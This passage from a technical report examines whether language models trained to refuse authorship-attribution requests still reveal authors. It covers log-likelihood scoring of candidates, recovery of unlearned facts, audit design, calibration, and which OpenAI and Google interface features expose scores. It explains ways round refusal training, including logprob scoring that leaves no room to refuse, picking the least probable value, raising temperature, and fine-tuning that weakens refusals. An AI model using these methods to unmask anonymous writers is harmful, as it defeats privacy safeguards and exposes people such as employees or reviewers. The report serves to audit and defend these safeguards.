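| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The replies revealed almost nothing about blood type, because their error was close to the 0.875 expected from random guessing among the eight types. The scores gave the right blood type 90 percent of the time. Insurance numbers were harder to recover, and more than half of the original error remained.

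Methods that directly lowered the probability of the private answers also left evidence of them in the model's probabilities. A model trained with one of these methods replied with nonsense when asked for a postcode, but the correct letters and digits had become the least probable valid ones. Choosing those recovered nearly 97 percent of the postcodes. An authorship safeguard that penalized correct names most heavily could fail in the same way, because the true author would stand out with an unusually low score.

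A method called negative preference optimization resisted this kind of recovery better, but it hid birth years less well in the first place, with an error of only 0.55. For postcodes and insurance numbers, a wider search through the model's most likely values still came closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses.

As a check, Hu, Tian and colleagues trained a model without the facts to be forgotten. Picking improbable values from this model gave roughly chance results, so the recovery method alone is unlikely to have produced the other results.

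The experiment supports the worry about name scoring, because both involve comparing possible answers to a question the model has learned not to answer. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be for authorship. A blood type is a single fact that the models had just memorized from four versions of the same question. A model learns to connect a name with a way of writing from many documents during its original training, and it may be unsure of the connection from the start. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than the ones that now identify reviewers and Reddit users.

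No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a model's author scores before and after training it to refuse attribution requests. In theory, the signal in name scores could survive, nearly vanish or reverse, and only measurements on the model in question can show which happens. There is stronger reason to expect text scores to survive, because refusal training doesn't act on them directly and each score combines evidence from hundreds of tokens.

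### Forgetting whose style it is

A developer could go further than refusals and try to remove what the model knows. For naming and name scoring, this means breaking the link between a person's name and their way of writing. The most thorough way is to retrain the model without that person's texts, as Hu, Tian and colleagues did with their small models. Retraining a leading model for every writer who asks would be impractical, and the training data would also have to exclude other people's quotations and copies of the writer's work. Desai and colleagues point out that writers can't remove their work themselves, because deleting posts from the web doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

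Unlearning takes less compute than retraining from scratch because it starts from the finished model. But Hu, Tian and colleagues found that settings that resisted recovery often substantially damaged the model's general usefulness, while settings that kept the model useful tended to leave recoverable traces. Prompt instructions and output filters are weaker still because they don't change the parameters, so anyone with full access to the model can recover the information immediately.

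Tests can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. Fable 5.2 identified none of the Reddit accounts it rated unfamiliar until Desai and colleagues raised its reasoning effort to the maximum, when it identified 8 percent of them. After unlearning, a model might likewise fail to name a writer when it answers quickly but succeed when it reasons at length.

A model that forgets a writer may also lose the ability to imitate that writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each, then asked it who had written them. Among the 166 accounts that were familiar to the model and that it could identify from real comments, it recognized at least one of its own imitations for 74, or 45 percent. Among the 219 accounts that it reported as familiar but could not identify, it did so for 9, or 4 percent.

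Recognition and imitation seem to draw on the same knowledge, but the test was weak because Opus 5.5 was judging its own work and might connect a comment with an account for reasons that a human reader would not notice. If the two abilities do go together, whether losing them is harmful depends on who is being imitated. Few people have a legitimate need for fake comments by a pseudonymous Reddit user, and losing that ability would reduce impersonation. But a student who wants a parody of a famous novelist would lose something useful. A developer could therefore reasonably try to make a model unlearn private individuals but not well-known authors, if it could find a dependable method and decide who counts as private.

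Even perfect forgetting would do little to prevent text scoring, because the person doing the scoring supplies the writing samples. The manager with emails from 12 employees could still get useful scores.

### Ceasing to adapt to a writer's style

Training would have to make the model's predictions depend less on the style of the preceding text to stop text scoring at its source, and this would also make the model worse at imitating a writer. The score compares the log-likelihood of a text by A after a sample of A's writing with its log-likelihood after a sample of B's. The average gap over many texts by A shows how strongly the scores point to A. It also shows how much better the model predicts A's next words after A's earlier ones than after B's, which is what lets it continue A's draft in A's voice. If the gap were zero for every writer, a sample of someone's writing would no longer help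 the model write like that person.

Reducing the gap only partly would give limited protection, because small differences per token add up over a text. Suppose training cut the gap in the earlier example by 80 percent, from 0.05 to 0.01 nats per token. A 300-token text would then give a total gap of 3 nats instead of 15, which still favors the right candidate by about 20 to 1. A 1,500-token text would give 15 nats again. The training would protect short messages much better than long ones, and users would lose most of the model's ability to match their style.

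In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to adapt in this way "in-context steerability". One of their examples is writing an email in the user's style. They built a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources and used it to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Many of the tasks show a model several answers or texts from one person and then measure how well it predicts the next.

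Ordinary instruction tuning had already damaged the model's ability to adapt to its users. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in only 7. On free-text tasks, the instruction-tuned model was worse at predicting the next text in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in only 2. On tests of general ability, however, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. A developer who checked only general benchmarks after privacy training could therefore miss a large loss in the model's ability to adapt.

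These results don't show how much instruction tuning protects writers. Sorensen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a person's next answer from that person's earlier ones. Attribution also requires a comparison with predictions from someone else's answers, which they did not make. Instruction tuning may make all human writing less probable by shifting probability toward the polished prose of an assistant. That would worsen predictions without narrowing the gap between candidates' scores. The lower attribution accuracy of chat-tuned models suggests that the gap narrows somewhat, but it clearly doesn't close.

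Developers also have a commercial reason to reverse this damage, since users want models that adapt to them. Sorensen and colleagues propose doing this by fine-tuning a base model on many small sets of examples, each from a single person or source, so that the model learns to adjust to whatever it has just read. On free-text tasks that the models had not trained on, the method matched the base model in 28 comparisons, beat it in 4 and did worse in 1. If such methods spread, assistants will get better at writing in a user's voice, and the scores they assign to text will probably distinguish writers better.

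A developer might train a model to adapt to a writer's style when a user asks for help with a draft and to ignore style otherwise. Someone who can score any text in any context could get around this by presenting a candidate's sample as the user's earlier writing and the disputed text as its continuation. The model would have to adapt, because a real user with a draft would need it to. A developer who wants to offer that help will have to protect writers by limiting who can read the scores.

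## Testing whether a model's scores reveal what its answers withhold

Limiting who can read a model's scores is worthwhile only if the scores identify authors. To test this, an auditor can ask the model who wrote each of a set of disputed texts, then compare the log-likelihoods it assigns to each text when the text follows a sample of each candidate's writing. If the model declines every question but the true author's sample consistently produces the highest score, the scores still identify authors despite the refusal training.

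This test is easy to run, but its results can be misleading. A shared subject or a memorized text can raise the right candidate's score even when style plays no part, and very short texts can make a model look safe when its scores do reveal authors. Much of the work is therefore in choosing the texts.

### Choosing writers and texts

The auditor has to know who wrote every text, so the writers should be people who have consented or whose signed work is in a public research dataset. The test needs at least two texts from each writer, one as the sample and one as the disputed text. Scoring the texts doesn't require names, so the auditor can label the candidates A to J and keep the key offline. Desai and colleagues took a similar precaution with the ICML reviews, sending the model providers only the text of each review and checking the answers on their own computers.

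The texts should be newer than the model, so that it can't have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues treat only texts from after a model's release as completely safe, because a stated knowledge cutoff usually covers just the first stage of training. Private writing is another option, and four of these researchers and two PhD students contributed 398 of their own peer reviews.

Memorized texts can distort the results in either direction. If the model has memorized the disputed text, it predicts the text well after any candidate's sample, which shrinks the gaps between candidates and makes the safeguard look better than it is. But if the disputed text and a sample appeared together in the training data, for instance in one blog's archive, the sample may help the model predict the text, which widens the gap for reasons unrelated to style. In name scoring, a high score may reflect a memorized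 byline rather than style.

A problem specific to recent texts is that AI may have written them. An AI-text detector flagged 770 of the 1,559 published peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected. The models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of those 770, so including such texts in an audit would make almost any model look safe.

Texts can also contain clues that make the task too easy. Of those 1,559 reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80 percent of these and 17 percent of the rest. The auditor should remove signatures, email footers and self-citations, or report results for those texts separately.

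The subject of a text is harder to control for. The candidates should write about similar subjects, and each writer's sample should differ in subject from that writer's disputed text. Film reviews come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, point out that different reviewers may cover the same film, but one reviewer hardly ever covers it twice. Still, a reviewer who watches mostly horror films will keep using the vocabulary of horror.

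An auditor can check whether the scores reflect subject more than style by adding decoys, which are texts by other people on the same subject as the disputed text. If the decoys often score higher than the true author's sample, subject has more influence on the scores.

Both ordinary and matched texts are worth testing. A manager trying to identify the author of a complaint will use clues from its subject, so ordinary texts show how exposed writers really are. Matched texts show whether writers would still be exposed if they avoided familiar subjects.

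### Running the trials

A trial can follow the design that Hu and colleagues used, with a few additions:

1. Pick ten candidates at random, take one sample from each, and pick a disputed text by one of the ten.
2. Show the model the samples and the disputed text, ask which candidate wrote it, and record whether the model refused, answered correctly or answered wrongly.
3. Score the disputed text after each of the ten samples and record where the true author ranks.
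4. To test name scoring, compare the ten names after the disputed text, and subtract each name's average score after unrelated texts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the version of the model from before refusal training.
6. Start again with new candidates.

With a commercial model, usually only the developer can do the fifth step, and outsiders can do the scoring only if the service allows it. An outside researcher could instead take an open-weight model, train it to refuse attribution requests, and run the trials on both the original and the trained version.

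With ten candidates, random guessing is right 10 percent of the time. The standard error of an accuracy p over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), so at chance level it is 3 percentage points for 100 trials and 1.5 points for 400. A result of 15 percent could therefore be luck after 100 trials but is very unlikely to be luck after 400.

The trials are not independent if they reuse the same few people. In the set of 398 private reviews, Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior reviewers from 66 percent of their ordinary reviews, but the other four contributors from 23 percent of theirs. More reviews from these six people would make the estimate for them more precise, but would reveal little about anyone else.

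Evaluators should also report results separately for each text length. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of stories over 4,000 words. A safeguard that passes a test on short comments may fail on a ten-page report.

### Asking and scoring the same model

Hu and colleagues published the first clear comparison of the two approaches. They used 62,000 film reviews by 62 people and a collection of 681,000 blog texts, and ran 100 trials for each experiment. These are the percentages of trials in which each method picked the right author, with one standard error:

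| | Film reviews | Blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 10 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, asked | 31 ± 4.6 | 22 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored | 79 ± 4.1 | 79 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B base model, scored | 85 ± 3.6 | 82 ± 3.8 |

The gap between asking the instruction-tuned model and scoring it is 48 points on film reviews and 57 on blogs, far too large to be due to chance.

However, Llama answered badly rather than refusing, and the two prompts differed. The question put all ten samples in one prompt for the model to compare, while scoring showed the model one sample at a time and compared the scores by arithmetic. Llama-2-70B-Chat couldn't attempt the question because the ten samples were too long for it, but its scores identified the right author in 79 percent of film review trials and 83 percent of blog trials.

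Asking the model directly also gave erratic results. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right on 69 percent of film reviews and 47 percent of blogs, while the newer GPT-4-Turbo was right on 34 percent of reviews and 62 percent of blogs. A better question might have closed much of the gap between asking and scoring. An auditor can make the comparison fairer by also asking about one candidate at a time, with the same sample and disputed text used for scoring.

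Comparing the scores of base and instruction-tuned models is more relevant to safeguards, because the prompts are identical and only the training differs. For Llama-3-70B, the differences of 6 and 3 points are within the margin of error. But Hu and colleagues tested four such pairs of Llama models on both datasets, and the instruction-tuned version did worse in all eight comparisons, by 9 points on average. Training a model to be an assistant therefore seems to weaken the signal somewhat, though the lowest instruction-tuned result was still 68 percent.

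The auditor should record the true author's rank in every trial, because counting only how often that author ranks first understates how much the scores reveal. With 50 film reviewers as candidates, the base model's scores ranked the right one first in 76 percent of trials and in the top five in 87 percent. Someone with 50 suspects could therefore usually cut the list to five without losing the true author, and then look for other evidence.

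Both datasets are also much older than Llama 3, so the model may have seen the texts in training. Auditors can use the figures to check that their software works, but new texts are better for judging a safeguard.

### Why odds of 446 to 1 are too confident

Hu and colleagues' example film review scored −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's, a gap of 6.1 nats. If the two reviewers were the only candidates and equally likely beforehand, the odds that the first wrote it would be about 446 to 1, or a probability of 99.8 percent.

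Subject matter doesn't obviously explain the gap. The disputed review is about a documentary on a lawyer who defended dictators. The first reviewer's sample is about a comedy, and the second's is about a drama on the Watergate scandal, which seems closer to the documentary's subject.

Yet the gap is less than 1 percent of either total. The review has a little over 300 words, so the gap averages less than 0.02 nats per word. The odds of 446 to 1 are right only if the model's probabilities match how the two people write. An error of 0.02 nats per word in the first reviewer's favor would produce the whole gap.

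Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) show in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* how far such odds can be from the truth. They studied LambdaG, a method that first replaces topic words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then compares each token's probability under a small model of the candidate's grammar with its probability under models built from other people's sentences, and adds up the log ratios. A total of 4 should mean that the text is 10,000 times more probable if the candidate wrote it than if someone else did. Many totals were between 50 and 100, and the highest was 3,321.84.

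Forensic scientists measure this problem with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or C_llr. If LR is the likelihood ratio that a method reports in favor of the same author, then

C_llr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A method that always reports even odds has an average penalty of 1, and lower is better. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Suppose a method always reports odds of 446 to 1 for one answer or the other and is right 85 percent of the time. Each mistake has a penalty of 8.8, so the average is 1.32, which is worse than always reporting even odds. If the same method reported odds of 5.7 to 1, which match its accuracy, the average would fall to 0.61. LambdaG's raw totals had an average penalty above 1 on every dataset in its original evaluation, even though they usually favored the correct answer.

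Barlow and colleagues attribute the inflation mainly to repetition. If a writer likes semicolons, the tenth semicolon in a text is weaker evidence than the first, but LambdaG counts it in full. In one criminal case they cite, a man impersonating his wife copied her fondness for semicolons and used even more than she did. A method that adds up every semicolon would treat the extra ones as further evidence that she wrote the text.

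Their explanation applies only partly to large language models. LambdaG uses only the current sentence as context, but a large model conditions on all the preceding text. By the tenth semicolon, it gives semicolons a higher probability whichever sample came first, so the tenth adds less to the gap. Other errors about a writer can still recur at many tokens.

The usual remedy is calibration. The analyst scores many pairs of texts whose authors are known, and fits a line that turns raw scores into realistic ones:

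calibrated log odds = α + β × raw log odds

With invented values of α = 0 and β = 0.3, for example, the 6.1 nats would become 1.83, and the odds would fall from 446 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The pairs used for the fit must resemble the case at hand, because a line fitted to film reviews may be wrong for office emails. Similar texts can be hard to find.

Barlow and colleagues therefore tried simpler corrections that need no such pairs. One divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens. The other multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text, which reduces the totals of repetitive texts the most. The second correction beat calibration in about 45 percent of tests across 15 datasets. Barlow and colleagues developed both corrections for LambdaG, so an auditor would have to check them before using them on a large model's scores.

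An audit that only ranks candidates can skip calibration, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. Calibration is essential when someone presents the gap between scores as the probability that a particular person wrote something. An employer who reads 446 to 1 as near certainty could easily dismiss the wrong employee.

A model's stated confidence can also be too low. On public texts, Fable 5.2's stated confidence in the authors it named averaged 17 percent, but it was right 27 percent of the time.

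### Taking the subject out of the score

A sample on the same subject helps a model predict what a disputed text will say. One way to reduce this advantage is to tell the model what the text says in advance, and score only how the writer says it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* does this in four steps:

1. An instruction-tuned model paraphrases the candidate's sample and the disputed text in a dry, neutral style. An invented sentence such as "I was, frankly, knackered by noon" might become "I was very tired at midday".
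2. A base model receives the neutral version of the sample followed by the sample itself, as an example of turning neutral text into this person's style. It then receives the neutral version of the disputed text.
3. The software computes the average log-probability of the tokens in the original disputed text, given everything before it. A high score means that the example helped the model predict how the writer would phrase the content.
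4. If the scores of different texts have to be comparable, the software normalizes them.

The score in the third step is

score = (1/n) log P(disputed text | its neutral version, the sample, the sample's neutral version)

where n is the number of tokens in the disputed text.

Scores for different candidates for a single text can be compared without normalization because they all cover the same tokens. Because some texts are easier to predict than others whoever wrote them, verification scores do need to be normalized. This can be done by subtracting the score the text gets without any example, which shows how much the example helped, or by comparing the text's score with those it gets after examples by other writers. For verification, the method also swaps the two texts and averages the results.

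The researchers also tested the method without the neutral versions, so that the model simply continues from one text to the other. This made little difference, and sometimes even improved the results, when authors tended to stick to their subjects. Performance dropped sharply when the subjects had little connection with the authors. An auditor can make the same comparison. If plain text scoring does well on ordinary texts but badly on matched ones, and the neutral versions restore much of the accuracy, the scores still contain information about style that plain scoring misses.

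The table shows the method's accuracy with base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The texts come from PAN, a series of competitions in analyzing authorship.

| Texts | Candidates | Gemma, 1B | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 4B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction (PAN12) | 3 to 14 | 33% | 44% | 61% | 71% |
| Fan fiction (PAN18) | 5 to 20 | 46% | 52% | 63% | 70% |
| Fan fiction (PAN19) | 9 | 70% | 72% | 84% | 89% |
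| Company emails (PAN11) | 26 or 72 | 24% | 23% | 24% | 21% |

Accuracy rises with model size on all three sets of fiction, which suggests that a leading model's scores would reveal more. The emails are an exception. The researchers think this is probably because the dataset is noisy, with erroneous messages and irregular numbers of candidates.

Accuracy on the emails was 21 to 24 percent, higher than any of the trained systems in the comparison achieved. With so many candidates, guessing would be right only about 2 percent of the time, so these results are at least ten times better than chance. An auditor who reported only the raw percentages could mistake a serious leak for a minor one.

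The researchers tested verification on 11 datasets and measured F1, which falls when a method misses pairs by the same author or links texts by different authors. Scoring with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged an F1 of 74.9. The better of two prompting methods, using a Mistral model of the same size, averaged 57.3.

That comparison favors scoring somewhat. The researchers used 2,000 labeled pairs from each task's training data to set the minimum score for a match. They also took the examples by other writers from the same data, which they say would not be feasible in practice. Without those examples, the average was 70.3, still well above the result for prompting. As in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the prompted model answered the question rather than refusing.

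The verification results also depend on what the posts are about. In two sets of Reddit posts, the scoring method's F1 was 78 and 84 when the subjects could vary, and fell to 68 and 69 when the organizers controlled for them. A trained system called STAR fell from about 80 to below 60 on the same posts.

Text length can mislead in verification too. The example helps the model most with the first few tokens, when the model has seen little of the disputed text's style. Short texts therefore tend to score higher than long ones when the method subtracts the score without an example. A threshold chosen on one dataset usually worked fairly well on others, but it did much worse when one of the datasets was fan fiction that varied greatly in length. An auditor who wants to know whether scores can link two accounts should set the threshold on texts about as long as the accounts' posts.

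### One model for each author

Another approach is to train a separate copy of a model on each candidate's writing and attribute the disputed text to the author whose copy gives it the lowest perplexity. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their method correctly attributed 99.5 percent of film reviews by 62 people, 83.6 percent of posts by 50 bloggers, 74.9 percent of articles by 50 news writers, and 94.5 percent of articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. A simpler classifier that counts short sequences did better on both sets of news articles.

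These figures required a lot of writing by each person, including about a thousand reviews by each film reviewer. An auditor can compare the refusing model's results with them. If small models trained on individual authors can tell the writers apart but the refusing model's scores cannot, the texts contain enough evidence to distinguish the writers, and the failure is due to the refusing model or the scoring method.

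Accuracy varied widely among the 50 news writers. The method was right for every article by some writers but for only 14 percent of the articles by one. An auditor who reports only an average could miss a group of writers who can be identified from the scores nearly every time.

The amount of text needed also depends on the material. In *ALMs*, an earlier version of the work, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024) found that 70 percent accuracy took 40 tokens for blog posts but 400 for news articles. They warn that topical patterns may have raised the scores on both datasets.

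Huang and colleagues argue in the later paper that it wouldn't matter if the test texts were already in GPT-2's training data, because every author's model starts from the same copy of GPT-2. This is right if that earlier training raises every score equally. But training a copy on more posts from one blog might also improve its recall of the blog's other posts, which would raise only that author's score, so new texts are still the safer choice.

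They also found that nouns carried more information about the author per word than function words such as "of" and "the", on which Mosteller and Wallace relied. In one blog post about a new fast-food restaurant, the strongest clue was the word "towns", which the blogger used to joke about how the locals behave compared with people elsewhere. The word relates to the topic, but using it that way is a matter of style. Masking every noun would remove this evidence of style along with the topic, so a test on masked texts may underestimate what an unmasked text reveals about its author.

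### What larger models change

Hu and colleagues scored Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the style transfer experiments stopped at 24 billion. The 2026 results on leading models come from asking the model who wrote a text rather than scoring candidates by log-probability, and they suggest that the gap in accuracy between the two methods may have narrowed. Fable 5.2 names more than half of the ICML reviewers without a list of candidates or any writing samples, a much harder task than the one Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed. An auditor who tests a model of this kind will likely find that its accuracy before refusal training is high under both methods.

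Scoring may understate what such a model can do, because the model usually reads the disputed text once, with no chance to reason. Fable 5.2 recognized accounts it barely knew far more often when it reasoned at length. A model whose name scores are at chance might therefore still be able to name the author if someone persuaded it to try.

Work on the related problem of identifying which family of AI models wrote a text supports comparing likelihoods when the test material differs from the training material. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a system to model the text of each family, and attribute a new text to the family under which it is most probable. When both the type of text and the version of the AI model were new, the system was right 74 percent of the time, 9 percentage points more than the best alternative. But the "authors" are AI models that can produce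 unlimited samples, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

### Reading the results

An auditor should read the answers and the scores together, because the meaning of a score can depend on how the model answered and how it performed before refusal training.

| When asked | When scored | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right author | Any result | The safeguard fails against someone who simply asks. |
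| Answers wrongly | Well above chance | The model is not refusing. This is what Hu and colleagues observed, and it is not a test of refusal training. |
| Refuses | As accurate as before refusal training | The training hides the answer but leaves the evidence, so writers depend on limits on who can read the scores. |
| Refuses | Less accurate than before, but above chance | The training weakened the evidence. Longer texts may restore the accuracy. |
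| Refuses | At chance, but well above it before training | The training removed the evidence that this method can detect in texts of this length. |
| Refuses | At chance both before and after | The test was too weak to show anything. Longer texts or fewer candidates may help. |
| Refuses | Reliably below chance | The scores still identify authors, but in reverse. |

A model's scores can still reveal the author when its top choice is right less often than chance, a result easily mistaken for success. Suppose training has pushed down the scores of correct names, so that the true author has the lowest of ten scores in 40 percent of trials. The highest-scoring name would rarely be right, but anyone who knew of the pattern could pick the lowest and be right four times as often as by guessing. Detecting this pattern requires the true author's rank in each trial, not just the accuracy of the top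 choice.

Text scoring and name scoring can also disagree. If name scores fall to chance while text scores stay high, the training has helped well-known writers whom someone might try to identify without samples, but not an office worker whose manager has a folder of emails. If text scores are high on ordinary texts but at chance on matched ones, the model is mostly recognizing subjects. The worker is still exposed, and so is any innocent colleague who writes about the same subjects.

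An auditor who gets 40 right answers in 400 trials with ten candidates has done no better than chance, but can't rule out a true accuracy of 13 percent. The scores may also identify authors more accurately on longer texts or with more than one sample per candidate.

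## Listing what each interface returns

A model's developer can read every score the model computes. Everyone else sees only what the interface returns, which may be a log-probability for each token they send or just the model's reply. Even if a model refuses to identify authors, a writer can therefore be identifiable through one interface and fairly well protected through another. An outside auditor should first list what the interface returns, then work out whether that is enough for text scoring, name scoring or neither.

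### The checklist

| Feature | Does it permit text scoring? | Does it permit name scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-token logprobs | Yes, with one request per candidate | Yes, with one request per name |
| Output-token logprobs | No | Only for a name the model generates |
| Several alternatives at each position | Slowly and incompletely, if the model will continue the user's text | For names whose tokens are among the alternatives |
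| Logit bias | Not alone | Not alone, but it can make names more likely to appear |
| Temperature control | No | Not alone, but it affects what repeated replies reveal |
| Continuation of user-written text | Not alone | Not alone |
| Base models | Not alone, but their scores are usually more accurate | Not alone, but they have no refusal training |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the service reports the loss on a text the user supplies | Not alone, but it can weaken refusals |

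Input-token logprobs are the most direct way to get both kinds of score. The manager with 12 employees would need only 12 requests to score the unsigned complaint after each employee's emails. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so it can't refuse.

Output-token logprobs cover only the tokens the model writes, and someone else wrote the disputed text. If the manager pastes in the complaint and the model replies that it can't identify the author, the logprobs cover only that reply. Asking the model to repeat the complaint doesn't help, because each next token is nearly certain once the model is copying, no matter who wrote the original. The logprobs then measure how reliably the model copies. No one could wait for the model to produce the text by chance either, since the film review that Hu and colleagues scored at −958 nats had a probability of about 1 in 10⁴¹⁶.

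Name scoring needs less from the interface, because a name is short enough for the model to generate. If the model answers with a name, the output-token logprobs show how probable that name was. If it refuses, the names have to be found among the alternative tokens. In the earlier invented example, refusal training left name A with a probability of 0.012 and name B with 0.003. If replies began with a name, both could appear in a list of the 20 most likely first tokens, and anyone could see the gap of 1.4 nats between their logprobs even though the model refused. But real replies often begin with other words, and two names may share a first token.

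Alternatives also provide a slow way to score a text. The user sends the sample and the first part of the disputed text, asks for one more token, and looks among the alternatives for the token that actually comes next in the text. The user then adds that token to the input and repeats. With 12 candidates and a 300-token complaint, this takes 3,600 requests instead of 12.

Some tokens will be missing from the list. A token outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, or 4.8 percent, because at least 20 others are as probable. With only five alternatives, the limit is 1/6, or about 17 percent. A missing token can still be informative, because it is no more probable than the least likely token listed. If a word has a probability of 0.03 after A's sample but is missing after B's, and the least likely of the 20 tokens listed after B's has a probability of 0.004, then A leads at that word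 by at least 2 nats. If the word is missing after both samples, we can't use it to tell which author is likelier. Unusual words are the most likely to be missing, and they may be the most characteristic of the writer.

This method also requires the model to continue the user's text instead of replying to it. Completion interfaces do this by design. A chat interface presents the text as a message, so the most probable next token may be the first word of a reply. A user can ask a chat model to continue the text, but the probabilities then depend on that instruction as well as the text, and the model may refuse.

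Logit bias returns no scores. It adds a number to a token's logit before the model picks the next token, so adding the same positive number to two names makes both more likely without changing the ratio of their probabilities. Combining it with logprobs revealed more before OpenAI changed how the two work together in March 2024.

The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it samples tokens at the model's original probabilities, so the share of replies that give a name is an estimate of that name's probability. In the invented example, 1,000 replies would include about 12 with A and 3 with B. At a temperature of 0, every reply would be a refusal. At 2, if each reply were a single token, refusals would fall from 98 to about 81 percent, and A would appear in about 9 percent of replies. An auditor should therefore record whether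 an interface has a temperature setting and the highest value it accepts.

A base model has had no refusal training, but the user still needs some way to read or estimate its probabilities. Customers who fine-tune their own copy of a model could weaken its refusals or, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2, specialize it in one writer. A fine-tuning service can also report the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, on a user's own test file. The loss is normally minus the average log-probability per token, so it shows how probable the text is under the model.

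### OpenAI

OpenAI once offered nearly everything on the checklist through its Completions interface. The interface's reference page, *Create completion*, describes an "echo" setting that returns the prompt along with any new text. It also describes options for up to five alternative tokens per position, logit biases from −100 to 100 and temperatures up to 2. With both echo and logprobs on, a user could score a whole text in one request.

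OpenAI closed this route in stages. In July 2023, it labeled the interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it publicly. In October 2023, input-token logprobs stopped working for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the interface's instruction-tuned model. They remained available for a while for the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002, so outsiders could still score texts directly on those.

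OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is retiring, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three models. Fine-tuned versions of the two base models had until October 23. By November 18, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having closed on time. The Completions reference still names all three as options, so it doesn't reliably show which models are available. An auditor can instead ask the interface for its current list of models. That list may not apply to every customer, because OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for those who want to keep using a retired model.

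Output-token logprobs lasted longer. GPT-4o returns them, but OpenAI will retire it and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. The company has been stricter with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user reports that no reasoning model had returned logprobs since the first, o1-preview, including GPT-5.

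GPT-5.1 returned logprobs again when developers turned reasoning off. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user pointed out that OpenAI had not listed this among the model's new features. A second user tested four models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and all four returned logprobs for the tokens they generated. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three returned a general server error when the user requested two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still returned the error.

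Someone who tested GPT-5.4 only once might have concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn the feature. All four models also accepted requests that set a number of alternatives without asking for logprobs, but returned no scores. An auditor should therefore check the returned data as well as whether the request succeeded, record any error message, and try again on another day.

As of November 25, 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* requires developers using the GPT-6 family to remove the logprob settings, temperature and top-p (a setting that excludes unlikely tokens) from any request that has reasoning on. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they return no logprobs. It can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The guide implies that these three still return output-token logprobs with reasoning off, but the tests on earlier models are a good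 reason to check.

OpenAI's best models used to let users turn reasoning off. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's page for the top model of an earlier family, still lists "none" among the effort settings. OpenAI's newer top models lack that setting, so someone who wants logprobs has to use a weaker model. Turning reasoning off may also reduce accuracy, as lower reasoning settings did for Fable 5.2.

GPT-6.2 probably follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers two models, both available through the API since November 17. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the migration notes recommend the "low" reasoning setting for applications that currently use "none" or "minimal". OpenAI gives the same advice about "none" for GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't offer that setting. If GPT-6.2 can't turn reasoning off either, and the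 GPT-6 rule still applies, neither model returns logprobs. One test request to each model would show whether it does.

OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. Organizations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and on July 2 OpenAI excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't create new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they could remain usable for some time after fine-tuning closes.

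### Google

Google added output-token logprobs later than OpenAI and has since removed them from newer models. Dong (2025) announced the feature in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* on July 16, 2025, for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. The feature returned the logprob of each token the model generated and of 1 to 20 alternatives to it, but no logprobs for the user's text.

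One of Dong's examples nevertheless comes close to text scoring. An auto-complete program sends Gemini 2.5 Flash the sentence "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" one word at a time and reads the most likely next words at each step. After the last word, the suggestions include "diversity" and "food". The same loop could score a disputed text if the program looked up the writer's actual next word each time.

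In another example, from Dong, the model classifies a restaurant comment as positive, negative or neutral, and a setting restricts its reply to those three labels. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to about 98, 0.8 and 0.4 percent. If the labels were candidates' names, the differences between their logprobs would be name scores. A fixed list of names might also leave the model no way to decline. Developers who offer this kind of restriction should test their safeguard with it switched on, whether or not they return logprobs.

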